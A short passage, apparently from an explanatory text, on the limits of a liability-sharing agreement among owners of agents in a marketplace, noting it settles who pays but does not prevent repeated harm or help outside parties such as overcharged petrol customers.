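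An agreement like this settles who pays, but it doesn't stop the third payment. It is most useful for losses that money can repair and the participants can afford. It does little for people outside the agreement, such as customers who paid too much for petrol, unless the companies or the law give them a claim against the group. In an open marketplace, the manufacturer would first have to find the other agents' owners and persuade them to sign.
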